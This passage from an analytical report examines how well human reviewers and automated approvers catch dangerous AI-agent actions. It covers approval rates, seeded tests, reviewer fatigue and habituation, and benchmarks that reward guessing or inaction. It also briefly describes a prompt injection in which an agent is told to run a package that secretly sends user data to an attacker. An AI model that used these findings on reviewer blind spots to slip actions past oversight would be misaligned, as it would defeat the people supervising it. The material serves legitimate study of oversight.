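
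To measure quality, they counted six kinds of "review smells", or warning signs in the review process: a decision that took more than two days, a change of more than 500 lines, more than three rounds of requested changes, a missing description or context, no reviewer other than the author, and one reviewer handling at least half of an author's pull requests. The table compares the period before AI with the agent period.

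| How the project adopted AI | Share of projects | Days per 1,000 lines | Requests with a smell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradually | 46% | 8.5, then 6.0 | 83.8%, then 85.8% (not significant) |
| Early and heavily, with language models | 22% | 5.4, then 5.3 (not significant) | 83.6%, then 88.0% |
| Rapidly, once agents arrived | 32% | 10.4, then 5.9 | 81.0%, then 83.5% (not significant) |

Review got 29% faster in the first group and 43% faster in the third, and quality by this measure didn't improve in any of them. The data don't establish that review got worse as it got faster, because none of the six smells measures whether a bug got through. Most of the gap in smells between AI-assisted and human-only review came from a single smell, the repeated use of one reviewer, which affected 16% of human-only reviews and 53% of those involving agents. A project that uses the same AI reviewer on every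 pull request will trigger it almost automatically, however good that reviewer is. Another smell, the slow decision, is itself a measure of time, so faster review lowers it by definition.

The speed measure also has a weakness. It divides by lines changed, so a project can look faster by submitting bigger changes. Zhong and colleagues found that reviews involving agents tended to cover larger changes in the two groups that sped up, but the overall share of very large changes stayed flat, so size probably doesn't fully explain the speedup.

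What people did in the faster reviews is more worrying than the smell counts. In 75% to 95% of reviews that an agent began or that involved several agents, the agents took over the inspection and posted a summary, and a person replied with one short comment. One reviewer wrote, "I cannot reproduce the bug, but the change looks very reasonable to me", and the project merged the change.

Other studies suggest that "reviewed" often no longer means that a person looked at the code. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that, among agent-written pull requests with a recorded review, 57.6% had comments only from AI and 8.1% only from people. The AI-only share was 52.9% for human-written code in the same projects, so the pattern isn't limited to agents' work. These figures may miss some human review, since a maintainer can read code without leaving a comment. *3100 Opinions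 on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that agent-written pull requests merge several times faster than human ones, with less discussion per line. It also found that different defensible analyses lead to different conclusions. By some measures, projects are fitting agents' code into their usual review; by others, most of it is reviewed only by the person running the agent, or by nobody. To find out whether the faster merging does harm, someone would have to follow the merged code and count the defects.

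### Whether benchmarks punish an agent for asking

Developers also choose models partly by benchmark scores, so a benchmark that penalises questions could discourage oversight before a product exists. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026) argue in *Designing for Doubt* that many benchmarks do penalise them. AgentBench, for example, scores database tasks by comparing the final state of the database with the correct one, so an agent that correctly guesses a missing record number gets the same score as one that checked. In WebArena, an agent that takes extra steps to check may reach the step limit and score nothing. They also cite Kapoor and colleagues, who observed that graders of web agents give zero both to an agent that declines to act and to one that leaks a user's credit card number.

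A little arithmetic shows why this favours guessing. Let p be the chance that a guess is right. If a wrong guess and a pause both score zero, guessing is worth p and pausing is worth nothing, so an agent should guess however small p is. In real use, a wrong guess has a cost L and a question costs the user some time q. If the answer settles the matter, asking is better whenever

(1 − p) × L > q

If an agent has a 90% chance of guessing right and a wrong guess does an hour's damage, guessing loses six minutes on average. Asking a question takes only two minutes, so the agent should ask.

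*PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer for different kinds of users. In one case, a cost-conscious user wanted a fixed price before the agent sent a job offer. The agent drafted an offer for $1,800 and stopped, saying it had sent nothing. The automatic checker gave it zero because the offer was unfinished, even though the agent had respected the user's limit. The user, who still wanted the hire, rated the result 2 out of 5, but gave 5 out of 5 to a different agent that also stopped before sending the offer.

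So pausing isn't always welcome, and making agents ask more doesn't fix the problem. In the same benchmark, forcing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to ask at least one question raised its score on ordinary information tasks by 0.013, well within the margin of error. On tasks that required an action, its score fell from 0.583 to 0.472, though the interval for that drop just reaches zero. The average number of steps on those tasks rose from 17 to about 26.

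Some benchmarks can reward inaction. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian report that an agent that returned nothing scored 38% on τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, ahead of GPT-4o. A grader that compares only end states can give credit for doing nothing as readily as for a lucky guess.

Several newer benchmarks score the decision to ask. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, took 300 programming and database tasks and removed, blurred or contradicted three to five pieces of information in each. One database task, for instance, calls for counting "quick pit stops" without defining quick. The agent can ask a simulated human, who answers only questions that target a real gap. The score, Ask-F1, combines two rates:

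- precision, the share of the agent's questions that address a real gap
- recall, the share of the gaps that its questions resolve

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

This score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays low if either is low. An agent that asks 50 questions and resolves four of five gaps has 80% recall but 8% precision, and scores 14.5%. An agent that never asks resolves nothing and scores zero.

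On the database tasks, GPT-5.3-Codex had 14.0% recall and 55.3% precision, and Claude Opus 4.6 had 61.2% recall and 54.3% precision. If each useful question resolved one gap in the information, Codex asked roughly one question for every four gaps and Claude asked slightly more than one per gap. Codex would have ranked far ahead on a count of interruptions, since it asked less than a quarter as many questions. But Codex completed only 5.3% of the tasks and Claude 39.3%, compared with 86.0% and 90.7% when they had the missing information from the start. Both models are now several generations old, and the researchers built the tasks so that nobody could pass without asking, so the difference in completion rates will be smaller in ordinary work. Training a smaller model to raise its Ask-F1 also led it to complete more tasks, which is some evidence that the score can serve as a target without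 becoming useless.

*iPrefBench* (2026), which tests phone agents, separates what an agent could infer about a user from what only the user can tell it, and penalises both silent guesses and needless questions. *AgentAbstain* (2026) pairs tasks where the agent should ask with near-identical ones where it should act, so an agent can't do well by always asking or always acting. *JarvisBench* (2026) uses only tasks in which an important decision belongs to the user and becomes clear after the work has begun.

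OpenAI has used system cards, the safety documents it publishes with its models, to report how often an agent asks for confirmation before a risky action. This measures safety more directly than Ask-F1, in which a question about a date format counts as much as one about deleting a database. But an agent could score 100% by asking for confirmation before every action, so readers also need the rate of needless confirmations. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian report a similar pair of measures for their own system of enforced pauses. In 144 scenarios, it blocked 87.5% to 91% of hazardous actions, and 75% to 92% of authorised scenarios remained usable.

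### Why load metrics are still worth having

Load metrics have advantages over everything that might replace them. Counting prompts requires no labels and no judgement about what was harmful, and the result is available the same day, whereas defect counts and crash rates take months or years. The news site VentureBeat, in *California DMV releases latest batch of autonomous vehicle disengagement reports*, similarly defended the disengagement reports as one of the few ways to compare the leading companies without federal rules.

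Crude figures can still support rough conclusions. Waymo reported 124 disengagements in 635,868 miles, or one every 5,128 miles, while Delphi reported 178 in 3,125 miles, or one every 18. Reporting habits alone probably don't explain a nearly 300-fold difference, although different roads and stages of testing may explain some of it. But a few borderline takeovers could have reversed the later 5% gap between Waymo and Cruise.

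The strongest reason to count prompts is that too many of them drive people to switch protection off, as some coding-agent users already do. Suppose an update makes an agent show 60 permission prompts per session instead of 10. A team that watches the count can find and fix the faulty rule before users save a rule that allows everything. Incident records wouldn't show the problem, because nothing has gone wrong yet.

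## Measuring what human reviewers actually catch

To find out whether an automatic approver misses more harmful requests than the people it replaces, someone has to test those people on requests already known to be harmful. The share of all requests they approve is almost no help in estimating how many harmful ones they miss.

### What approval rates leave open

In March 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and in August it gave the figure as 97%. The apparent drop in rejections from 7% to 3% could mean that users stopped reading the prompts, that the agent proposed fewer actions worth rejecting, or that Anthropic counted differently.

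An approval rate alone is weak evidence of how many harmful requests a reviewer catches. In the earlier example, a careful reviewer and one who rejected requests at random both approved 97%. An approval rate limits the catch rate only if harmful requests outnumber rejections. For example, if 10% of requests were harmful, reviewers who rejected 3% of requests could have caught at most 30% of the harmful ones.

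Anthropic contrasts the 3% with the 39% of plans that users reject, a plan being an outline of the work that Claude Code proposes before starting. It takes the gap as a sign that users look harder at plans. They may, but a plan also contains more to object to. A user who objects to 3% of individual steps and rejects any plan containing such a step would reject about 39% of 16-step plans (1 − 0.97^16) without reading any step more closely than a permission prompt. People also often reject a plan because they would prefer a different approach, not because they think it would cause harm.

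### How airports test baggage screeners

Nearly every bag at an airport is harmless too, so a screener who waved them all through would almost always be right. Many airports therefore use seeded tests, in which harmless items made to look dangerous appear among the real work. Their version is called threat image projection, and it works like this:

1. The software takes a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb and merges it into the image of a passenger's bag at a random position. For checked luggage, which screeners don't see in person, it can instead show a complete image of a bag that isn't there.
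2. The screener gets no warning, and presses a button if something looks suspicious.
3. A message then says whether the image was a test. The bag never contained the weapon, so a miss does no harm. If the screener caught the test, they examine the bag again without the added image, in case it also contains a real threat.
4. The software records a hit or a miss under the screener's personal login.

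The method is more than 25 years old. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) describes an early version for the US Federal Aviation Administration that stopped the conveyor belt whenever a screener missed a test image. Its use later lapsed. According to *Airport Passenger Screening*, a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) wasn't using projection in 2003 and had little information on how well its screeners detected threats.

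Airports typically add test images to between 1% and 4% of bags. European Union rules adopted in 2015 required that operators be able to set this percentage, that screeners get no hint of a coming test, and that the system keep each screener's results for at least 12 months. Some software clears simple images before a person sees them, and the rules barred it from clearing any image that contains a test item. Otherwise, the software could remove tests before they reached the screener. A company that puts an automatic approver in front of its human reviewers would need a similar rule to keep testing them.

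### What a test score is worth

How many test items does one person need? Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million test images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people and not from luck. It grew with the number of test images, n, as a standard formula predicts:

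reliability = n / (n + m)

Here m is the number of images at which half the variation in scores reflects real differences between screeners. It was about 40 in the first half-year, so a screener needed 93 images for a reliability of 0.7 and 159 for 0.8. By the last half-year m had doubled to about 81, because nearly everyone was scoring high and the scores no longer separated people well. The screeners may have improved or just learned to recognise the images.

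Buser and colleagues recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 where a score has consequences for the person, such as compulsory retraining. In the last half-year, 82% of screeners had seen too few images to reach that level. Scoring individual people who approve an agent's actions would be slow for the same reason. Someone who answers 40 requests a day, 2% of them tests, would need 125 working days to see 100 test items. A team's average is much easier to measure, because about 100 items spread across the whole team are enough to estimate it to within roughly ten percentage points.

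Projection scores help predict how well screeners catch actual prohibited items. The airport also ran covert tests, in which people tried to carry such items through security, and the screeners caught 79%. A screener whose projection score was one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% better odds of catching a covert item. But screeners scored higher on the projected images than in the covert tests, so one who catches 90% of projected images probably catches less than 90% of real threats.

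One reason may be that some of the images look wrong. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, had 51 screeners rate 600 test images from an airport where the average hit rate was 88%. The ratings implied that 34% of test images looked artificial or showed an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for images projected onto loose items in a tray, against 8% for bags. A reviewer could spot a fake permission prompt just as easily if, for instance, it proposed deleting a database in a project that has none.

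Reviewers' hit rates should also be reported with their false-block rates, because a screener who stops every bag catches every test. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*, studied 333 screeners of carry-on bags and found that the rate of alarms on bags without a test image ranged from 0% to 19%. Some of those alarms may have been correct, because the bags could have held real prohibited items. For checked luggage, they could measure false alarms properly because half of the test images showed harmless bags.

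Testing people also changes how they work. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had 102 students look for a letter T among Ls, with a T present in only 10% of ordinary trials. The students found more of these Ts when the researchers added test trials that always contained a T and told them afterwards where it was. In a further experiment with two kinds of target, detection improved mainly for the kind that appeared more often in the tests. This is a good reason to run seeded tests, but the score measures how people perform while being tested, and they may catch less once testing stops. Tests made up entirely of deletion commands might also do little to help a user spot a data leak.

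The tests also have to be run. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2016) found that nearly 14% of US airports had reported no projection results for fiscal year 2013. TSA blamed this partly on new X-ray machines that were incompatible with the software, which had left the tests off for an extended period.

### The study of 1,053 testers

In August 2026 Anthropic published a seeded test of people who approve an agent's commands. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment set up for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour was under study. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it ran nothing dangerous. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved, and Anthropic checked whether auto mode would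 have blocked the same commands.

The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic also reported that auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers approved and allowed 6 that testers stopped. The remaining cells of the table are calculated from these figures by subtraction.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped | 137 | 6 | 143 |
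| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If both had reviewed every command and either could have stopped it, they would have stopped 943, or 89.6%. Keeping the person would have stopped six more commands, or about half a percentage point, but would also have kept all the prompts.

Testers caught six of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed. They caught 13.6% of all the commands, so they would have caught about 16 of those 116 if their mistakes had been unrelated to auto mode's. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The commands that got past auto mode were apparently harder for people to catch too, which makes human review less useful as a backup.

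Letting testers overrule auto mode's blocks would have been far worse. If they had decided as they did in the study, testers and auto mode together would have stopped only the 137 commands that both rejected, or 13%. People would presumably look harder at a command that a model had just blocked, so this is close to a worst case.

The share of dangerous commands that testers stopped also fell within sessions, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. A team with longer sessions than these testers might therefore catch less than the 13.6% average. Claude Code users reject 3% of ordinary prompts, which is not much below 5%, so testers late in a session may hardly have been telling dangerous commands from harmless ones. Their rejection rate for harmless prompts in the study would settle this, but Anthropic doesn't report it.

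### How far the result reaches

With 1,053 testers, the margin of error on the 13.6% is about two percentage points either way. The test conditions are a larger source of uncertainty. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a command wiped the disk, which probably made them less careful than a programmer with a year's work in the folder. But they also knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful. It's hard to say which effect was larger, but even if people caught three times as many dangerous commands in their own projects, they would stop about 41%, less than half of auto mode's rate.

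Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so nobody had an earlier test to learn from, which avoids the training effect that Becker and colleagues found. But one item is almost no evidence of how well a particular tester catches dangerous commands. With the airport's m of 40, a one-item test would have a reliability of 1/41, or about 0.02. So the study can't show whether everyone catches about one command in seven or a careful minority catches nearly all of them. If there is such a minority, switching those people to auto mode could make them less safe.

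Anthropic also doesn't say how many different commands it used. If 1,053 people saw variations on a dozen commands, auto mode's 116 misses might all come from one or two of them, and its 89% would be much less certain than the sample size suggests.

The commands were "clearly dangerous", so the study leaves out cases where the danger depends on what the user meant. Deleting a branch, for example, is fine if the user wanted it gone. The user knows this, but a model has to infer it from the conversation. Anthropic's March post says that most of the auto mode misses it examined came from wrong inferences of this kind. People working on their own projects might do much better on such requests than the testers did on the clearly dangerous commands, but the study can't measure that.

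Finally, Anthropic sells auto mode, which outperformed the testers. The vendor recorded the testers' decisions, but Anthropic commissioned the study and published the results. Nobody else appears to have repeated it. To its credit, Anthropic published the paired counts, so readers can work out how little auto mode and the testers complemented each other.

Anthropic had sounded more cautious in March, when auto mode was missing 17% of a small set of real dangerous actions. It wrote then that switching was "arguably a regression" for someone who approves every action carefully, and that auto mode was not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure. The August study is consistent with this because it measured what typical people do with a stream of prompts, and Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

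In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% of practitioners said they read permission requests carefully. The study tested different people, but its catch rate of 17% even early in a session is a reason to expect that fewer people are careful than say they are. Nobody seems to have measured how much a truly careful programmer catches. The airport's screeners caught 79% in covert tests, but they have advantages that a programmer answering prompts in the middle of other work lacks: searching for threats is their job, they get training and regular feedback, and they usually change position after about 20 minutes.

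The day after Anthropic's announcement, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) accepted that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but pointed out that it would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands. He wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about prompt injection. He gave the example of a project that instructs the agent to run an innocent-looking package called `fetch-model-files`, which secretly sends the user's data to an attacker. A person who saw that command in an approval prompt would probably approve it too. A test built on clearly dangerous commands therefore gives little evidence of whether a person or auto mode would catch this kind of attack.

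### Testing reviewers in financial services

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, a September 2026 working draft by Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, proposes a way to check claims such as a bank's assurance to its regulator that a person approves everything its agent does. It sorts agents into tiers by how much they do on their own. In tier T2, a person approves every material action. In tier T3, the agent handles the whole task within set limits and asks for help when it is uncertain or meets a defined hazard.

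To classify an agent as T2, the bank has to show that human approvals are substantive. Setting the software to ask for approval isn't enough. The evidence can include how long reviewers take, how often they edit or reject a proposal, and whether they can see exactly which record will change. If the logs show that reviewers accept everything by reflex, the agent counts as T3 regardless of its settings, and the bank can't claim human approval as a safeguard.

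The logs have the same weakness as approval rates, but Hsu and colleagues also suggest seeded tests. The system would occasionally show the reviewer a materially wrong proposal, record whether they catch it, and block it before it takes effect. One of their example T2 agents processes loan applications and pauses before each entry it makes in the bank's systems. A test might put the wrong income into one of those entries. The reviewer would have to compare the entry with the applicant's documents to catch the error, which takes more work than recognising a dangerous command, so a bank's catch rate wouldn't be comparable with Anthropic's 13.6%.

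Who runs the test also matters. At the proposal's two lower levels of assurance, the bank supplies or produces its own evidence, and the draft acknowledges that banks have an incentive to classify their agents favourably. An independent assessor does the testing only at the third level. TSA's experience suggests this is worth paying for. Its local staff used to run covert tests at their own airports, and in 2015 it hired a contractor to run the same kind of test at 40 of them. According to GAO, screeners did worse in the contractor's tests than in the local ones. TSA suspected the local tests hadn't stayed secret. One smaller airport had trouble finding local staff to play passengers whom the screeners wouldn't recognise.

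The draft reports no results and sets no catch rate below which T2 becomes T3. Hsu and colleagues say the method needs labour protections and safeguards against using the scores to punish people. The airport figures support this, because a reviewer who has seen only ten test items could easily score badly by chance. The figures also don't show whether a reviewer who catches planted errors will catch an unusual real one.

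## How review quality changes with the number of requests

In Anthropic's test, 1,053 professional testers stopped a smaller share of dangerous commands as their sessions went on. If the prompts caused that decline, people who get fewer prompts should stop a larger share, and cutting oversight load could by itself make a system safer.

Whether it does depends on what the cut removes. When a filter lets some requests run without asking anyone, the share of all harmful requests that a person stops is:

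share of harmful requests that still reach the person × the person's catch rate

Suppose a reviewer who saw every request caught 10% of the harmful ones. If a filter spares the reviewer most of the prompts but lets 20% of the harmful requests run without review, the reviewer has to catch 12.5% of the remaining harmful requests to stop as many as before, which seems achievable. If the filter lets 70% of the harmful requests run, the reviewer has to catch 33% of the remaining ones.

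### Repeated warnings and false alarms

People get used to warnings within a few exposures. Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues, in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, scanned the brains of people looking at security warnings. Activity in visual-processing areas dropped sharply at the second exposure and kept falling. *Harnessing the Challenges and Solutions to Improve Security Warnings*, a review, cites an experiment in which the time people spent on a repeated message fell from about 15 seconds to 2 within three exposures. Reading a repeated message faster isn't always careless, since people already know what it says, but the command inside a permission prompt changes even though the prompt looks much the same each time.

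The effect also appears outside the laboratory. In a three-week field experiment reported in *Tuning out security warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018), people heeded permission warnings substantially less by the end. The decline was much slower when the warnings kept changing their appearance. So part of the problem is that the warnings look the same, which a designer could change without removing any prompts.

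*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) describes two reasons clinicians might ignore alerts. They might be overloaded by the amount of work and the effort of telling useful alerts from useless ones, or desensitised by seeing the same alert repeatedly. Halving the number of prompts should reduce overload, but desensitisation may continue if the remaining prompts all look alike.

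False alarms also make review worse. The review *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* covers 48 studies of alerts from patient monitors, of which 30 reported mainly negative effects and 14 positive ones. Several linked frequent false alarms to weaker responses from staff, who in some cases switched the alarms off. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* cites a study of UK hospitals in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts a shift overrode more of them than nurses who received fewer than 10. This is weak evidence of harm, because the study relied partly on self-reports and overriding more alerts is the right response if the extra ones are false.

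### Why people miss rare dangers

People also miss more targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* reports that in the experiment that made the effect widely known, detection fell from about 93% to 70% as the share of images with a target fell from 50% to 1%. Older vigilance research found a similar effect, but with signals that vanished after a moment. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* contrasts this with screening tasks, in which the image stays until the observer moves on. A permission prompt also stays on the screen, so the research on rare targets is a closer match than the vigilance research.

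The best test with professionals comes from breast-cancer screening. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 100 mammograms, 50 of them with cancer, into the normal work of an urban hospital over nine months. This raised the share of cases with cancer only from about 0.3% to about 1%. Later, six of the radiologists read all 100 in one sitting, so half the cases they saw had cancer. They missed 12% of the cancers, while the hospital's 14 radiologists had missed 30% of the same cancers in their daily work. All six found 7 of the 15 cancers that had been missed in the clinic, so at least those 7 were visible on the mammograms.

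The radiologists knew that the second reading was an experiment, so prevalence was not the only difference between the two conditions. Evans and colleagues argue that people should, if anything, try harder with real patients. However, *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* reports no rise in misses for rare lesions, perhaps because the task was easy.

Observers might miss more targets because they become worse at telling targets from harmless items (a loss of sensitivity), or because they demand more evidence before reporting a target (a shift in criterion). A shift in criterion should also produce fewer false alarms. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. The criterion shifted towards "no target" by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, a very large effect, and sensitivity showed no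 reliable change. The true shift is probably smaller, since small studies reported the largest effects, a common sign of publication bias. More than half of the comparisons that qualified also lacked usable data.

The mammography figures fit this explanation only partly. If only the criterion had moved, the standard formulas imply that false alarms would have fallen from 27% in the experiment to about 10% in the clinic, but they fell to 20%. With only 50 healthy cases, chance may explain the gap, but the radiologists could also have been worse at telling cancers from healthy cases on a normal working day than in the experiment.

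Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when observers learned after every trial whether they had been right. Users of coding agents get less feedback, because nobody tells them when they approve something harmful, so laboratory results may overstate the effect for them. But each approval that leads to no visible trouble may feel like confirmation.

For someone judging a cut in oversight load, the useful lesson is that the share of harmful requests matters as well as their number. Take 1,000 requests, of which 10 are harmful, and three filters that work differently:

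| What the filter does | What the person sees | Share harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Lets 900 harmless requests run | 100 requests, 10 harmful | 10% |
| Lets 900 random requests run | 100 requests, about 1 harmful | 1% |
| Blocks 9 of the harmful requests itself | 991 requests, 1 harmful | 0.1% |

The first filter gives the reviewer less work and more reason to look carefully. The second cuts the work just as much, but leaves harmful requests as rare as before and lets about nine of them run. The third prevents most of the harm, but makes the remaining dangerous request so rare that the reviewer will probably miss it. A team using a filter like the third shouldn't assume that its reviewers catch harmful requests as reliably as before.

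Other remedies have a poor record. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts to reduce the effect, including pairing searchers and forcing slower responses. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and they also raised false alarms. Forcing reviewers to wait before they can click "approve" might therefore do little. The test trials that Becker and colleagues scattered through the work did better, reducing misses without raising false alarms. Their last experiment suggests that the trials work by making targets seem more common, and that feedback alone doesn't produce the benefit.

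### Four hundred reviewers of agents' code

Screening experiments can't establish how people review the work of AI agents. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed the same code reviewers over time, using data from popular open-source projects between January and July 2025. They selected the 400 people who had each reviewed at least 10 pull requests written by agents such as GitHub Copilot and Devin, which gave 11,429 reviews. They then divided each person's reviews, in order, into ten equal parts, or deciles.

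| | First decile | Last decile |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approved the code | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviews that requested changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

The approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and comments fell by 22%. These figures compare the two ends of each person's reviews, which makes the change look as large as possible. The approval rate rose less between the first and second halves, from 30.1% to 36.8%. Of the reviewers, 52% became more approving, 28% became less approving and the rest didn't change. Even at the end, more than half of all reviews didn't approve the code, so "rubber-stamping" would be too strong a word for the average reviewer.

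As a control, Yu and colleagues collected reviews of 6,618 pull requests written by people in the same projects. In January, reviewers approved agents' code less often than human code (30.7% against 37.8%). By June, approval of human code had fallen to 29.1%, about ten points below the rate for agents' code, so reviewers hadn't simply become more lenient towards everyone. But this comparison uses monthly averages, because only 26 people had enough reviews in both periods to compare with themselves.

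The researchers consider three explanations: justified trust, workload and habituation. Reviewers may trust an agent's code because they have learned from experience that it is usually good. Workload may also have grown, since the median time from the opening of a pull request to its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. That suggests a growing queue, though it doesn't show how long anyone spent reading.

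Yu and colleagues favour habituation as the explanation, mainly because reviewers whose approval rates rose more also tended to cut back more on comments (a correlation of −0.56). They argue that reviewers with justified trust would approve more but keep inspecting as closely.

That inference is weaker than it looks, because a reviewer who approves a change usually has less to object to. In the extreme case where approvals never carry comments on specific lines, the 72.1% of early reviews that didn't approve would have averaged 1.40 comments each. If that average never changed, the rise in approvals alone would bring the overall figure down to 0.81, which accounts for almost all of the fall to 0.79. Real approvals sometimes carry comments, so the rise probably explains less. Separate comment counts for approved and unapproved changes would help to show how much it explains.

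The control also doesn't separate trust from habituation, since both would make reviewers more lenient towards agents in particular. Approval followed a person's experience more closely than the calendar date, but this fits both explanations, because trust also builds with experience. All four main agents in the data received updates during the period, so their code may have improved. The typical pull request didn't get smaller, which makes it less likely that the work became easier.

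The study didn't measure the code's quality, so reviewers may have approved more because there were fewer bugs or because they missed a larger share of them. The study also didn't vary the number of pull requests, so even if habituation is the right explanation, reviewers who got fewer requests might not have stayed more careful.

*Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, September 2026), a follow-up, looked for habituation in the wording of the comments. It found no clear trend in the variety of words, the amount of technical detail or the share of comments that asked for something specific, all of which might fall if reviewers were commenting out of habit. Average comment length was 17.6 words in the first decile and 17.5 in the last. The follow-up also found a rise in approvals, but this isn't an independent replication because it used the same reviewers and the same reviews.

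The follow-up did find that each person's later comments differed from their earlier ones by more than chance would produce. The researchers compared comments using a language model that turns each one into a list of numbers representing its meaning. But reviewers changed in different directions, and the mix of topics shifted, so the difference may only reflect a change in what people were reviewing. A classifier trained on these numbers to identify comments from the later half of a person's reviews scored 0.74 on F1, which combines precision and recall, as Ask-F1 does for agents' questions. Always guessing "later" scored 0.71. This small improvement is weak support for the habituation monitor the researchers suggest, particularly since later comments aren't necessarily careless.

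Together, the two studies are good evidence that reviewers approve agents' code more readily as they gain experience, but weak evidence that they have stopped reading it properly.

### A model of a reviewer who tires

Turan turns the idea of limited attention into a formula. The reviewer's reliability r, meaning the chance that they stop a dangerous action put in front of them, depends on the number of requests l they have handled:

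r(l) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, l − C))

A reviewer with a capacity (C) of 25 is perfectly reliable for the first 25 requests. Each request after that lowers reliability by 0.02, so it is 0.6 at the 45th request and 0.2 at the 65th. It then stays at 0.2, so the reviewer misses four in five dangerous actions.

Turan applied this to 125 actions that a coding agent might take. Fixed rules gave the clear cases a risk score, and a language model scored the ambiguous ones. Actions above a cut-off score went to the simulated reviewer, and the rest ran. A dangerous action could therefore get through if the guard didn't escalate it or if a tired reviewer approved it. Turan tried different cut-offs to find the escalation rate at which the fewest dangerous actions got through.

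| Capacity C | Best escalation rate | Dangerous actions let through at that rate | Let through when everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

At C = 25, escalating everything puts 125 requests in the queue, and the reviewer handles almost half of them at the lowest reliability. If the dangerous actions were spread evenly through the queue, the reviewer would miss about 52% of them. Turan's figure is 57%, presumably because more of the dangerous actions came late. Escalating 64% of requests shortens the queue to 80. The guard then lets some dangerous actions run without review, but the reviewer catches enough of the others that fewer are missed in total.

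The formula also implies that dropping an early request from review, while the reviewer is still perfect, helps only if that request's risk of being harmful is below 80% of the average. Any harm in the dropped request is missed, so the expected loss equals its risk. But every later request moves one place forward, which raises the chance of catching any harmful request between the 26th and 65th places by 0.02. If a share b of all requests is harmful, those 40 places hold 40b harmful requests on average, so the reviewer catches 0.02 × 40b = 0.8b more harmful requests on average.

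Dropping requests at random therefore makes things worse, even in a model based on reviewer fatigue. A guard helps only if it can pick out requests that are safer than the rest.

The simulation doesn't show that real reviewers behave this way. Turan states that the fatigue curve, including its slope and floor, is an assumption. Any curve that falls steeply enough will make the best escalation rate less than 100%. The simulated reviewer also starts out perfect, while Anthropic's testers stopped only about one dangerous command in six when they were fresh. And the simulated reviewer never recovers, though a person might after a break.

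The set of 125 actions is small, and Turan deliberately weighted it towards hard cases. One person labelled 83 of them dangerous, a far higher share than an agent would produce in normal use. The three reviewers who also labelled them were personas played by a language model. Turan proposes a study that would fit the curve to real reviewers, which would be more useful than further simulation.

### Whether less practice erodes skill

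In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) are more pessimistic about what happens to people who supervise agents, and summarise their view as "oversight degrades the overseer". The argument goes back to Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 work on the "ironies of automation". An automated system handles the ordinary cases and leaves the operator the difficult ones. The operator therefore gets less practice and knows less about what the system has been doing, and so is least prepared for the cases that matter most.

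If that is right, reducing oversight load could make review worse. A programmer who answers three prompts a day may read each one carefully and still not understand the code well enough to recognise a dangerous one.

Mitchell and colleagues draw on several kinds of evidence, and little of it comes from people supervising agents.

| Claim | Evidence from agents | Evidence from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
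| Overseers take shortcuts | Interviews with developers, users' own accounts | Studies of people who rely too much on AI advice |
| Overseers lose track of what the system is doing | Interviews with developers | Research on older automation, including drone control |
| Overseers lose the skills they need | No measurements | Doctors using AI in colonoscopy, students' and others' use of chatbots |
| Careless approvals make later models worse | None; an argument about training | Studies of chatbots that flatter their users |

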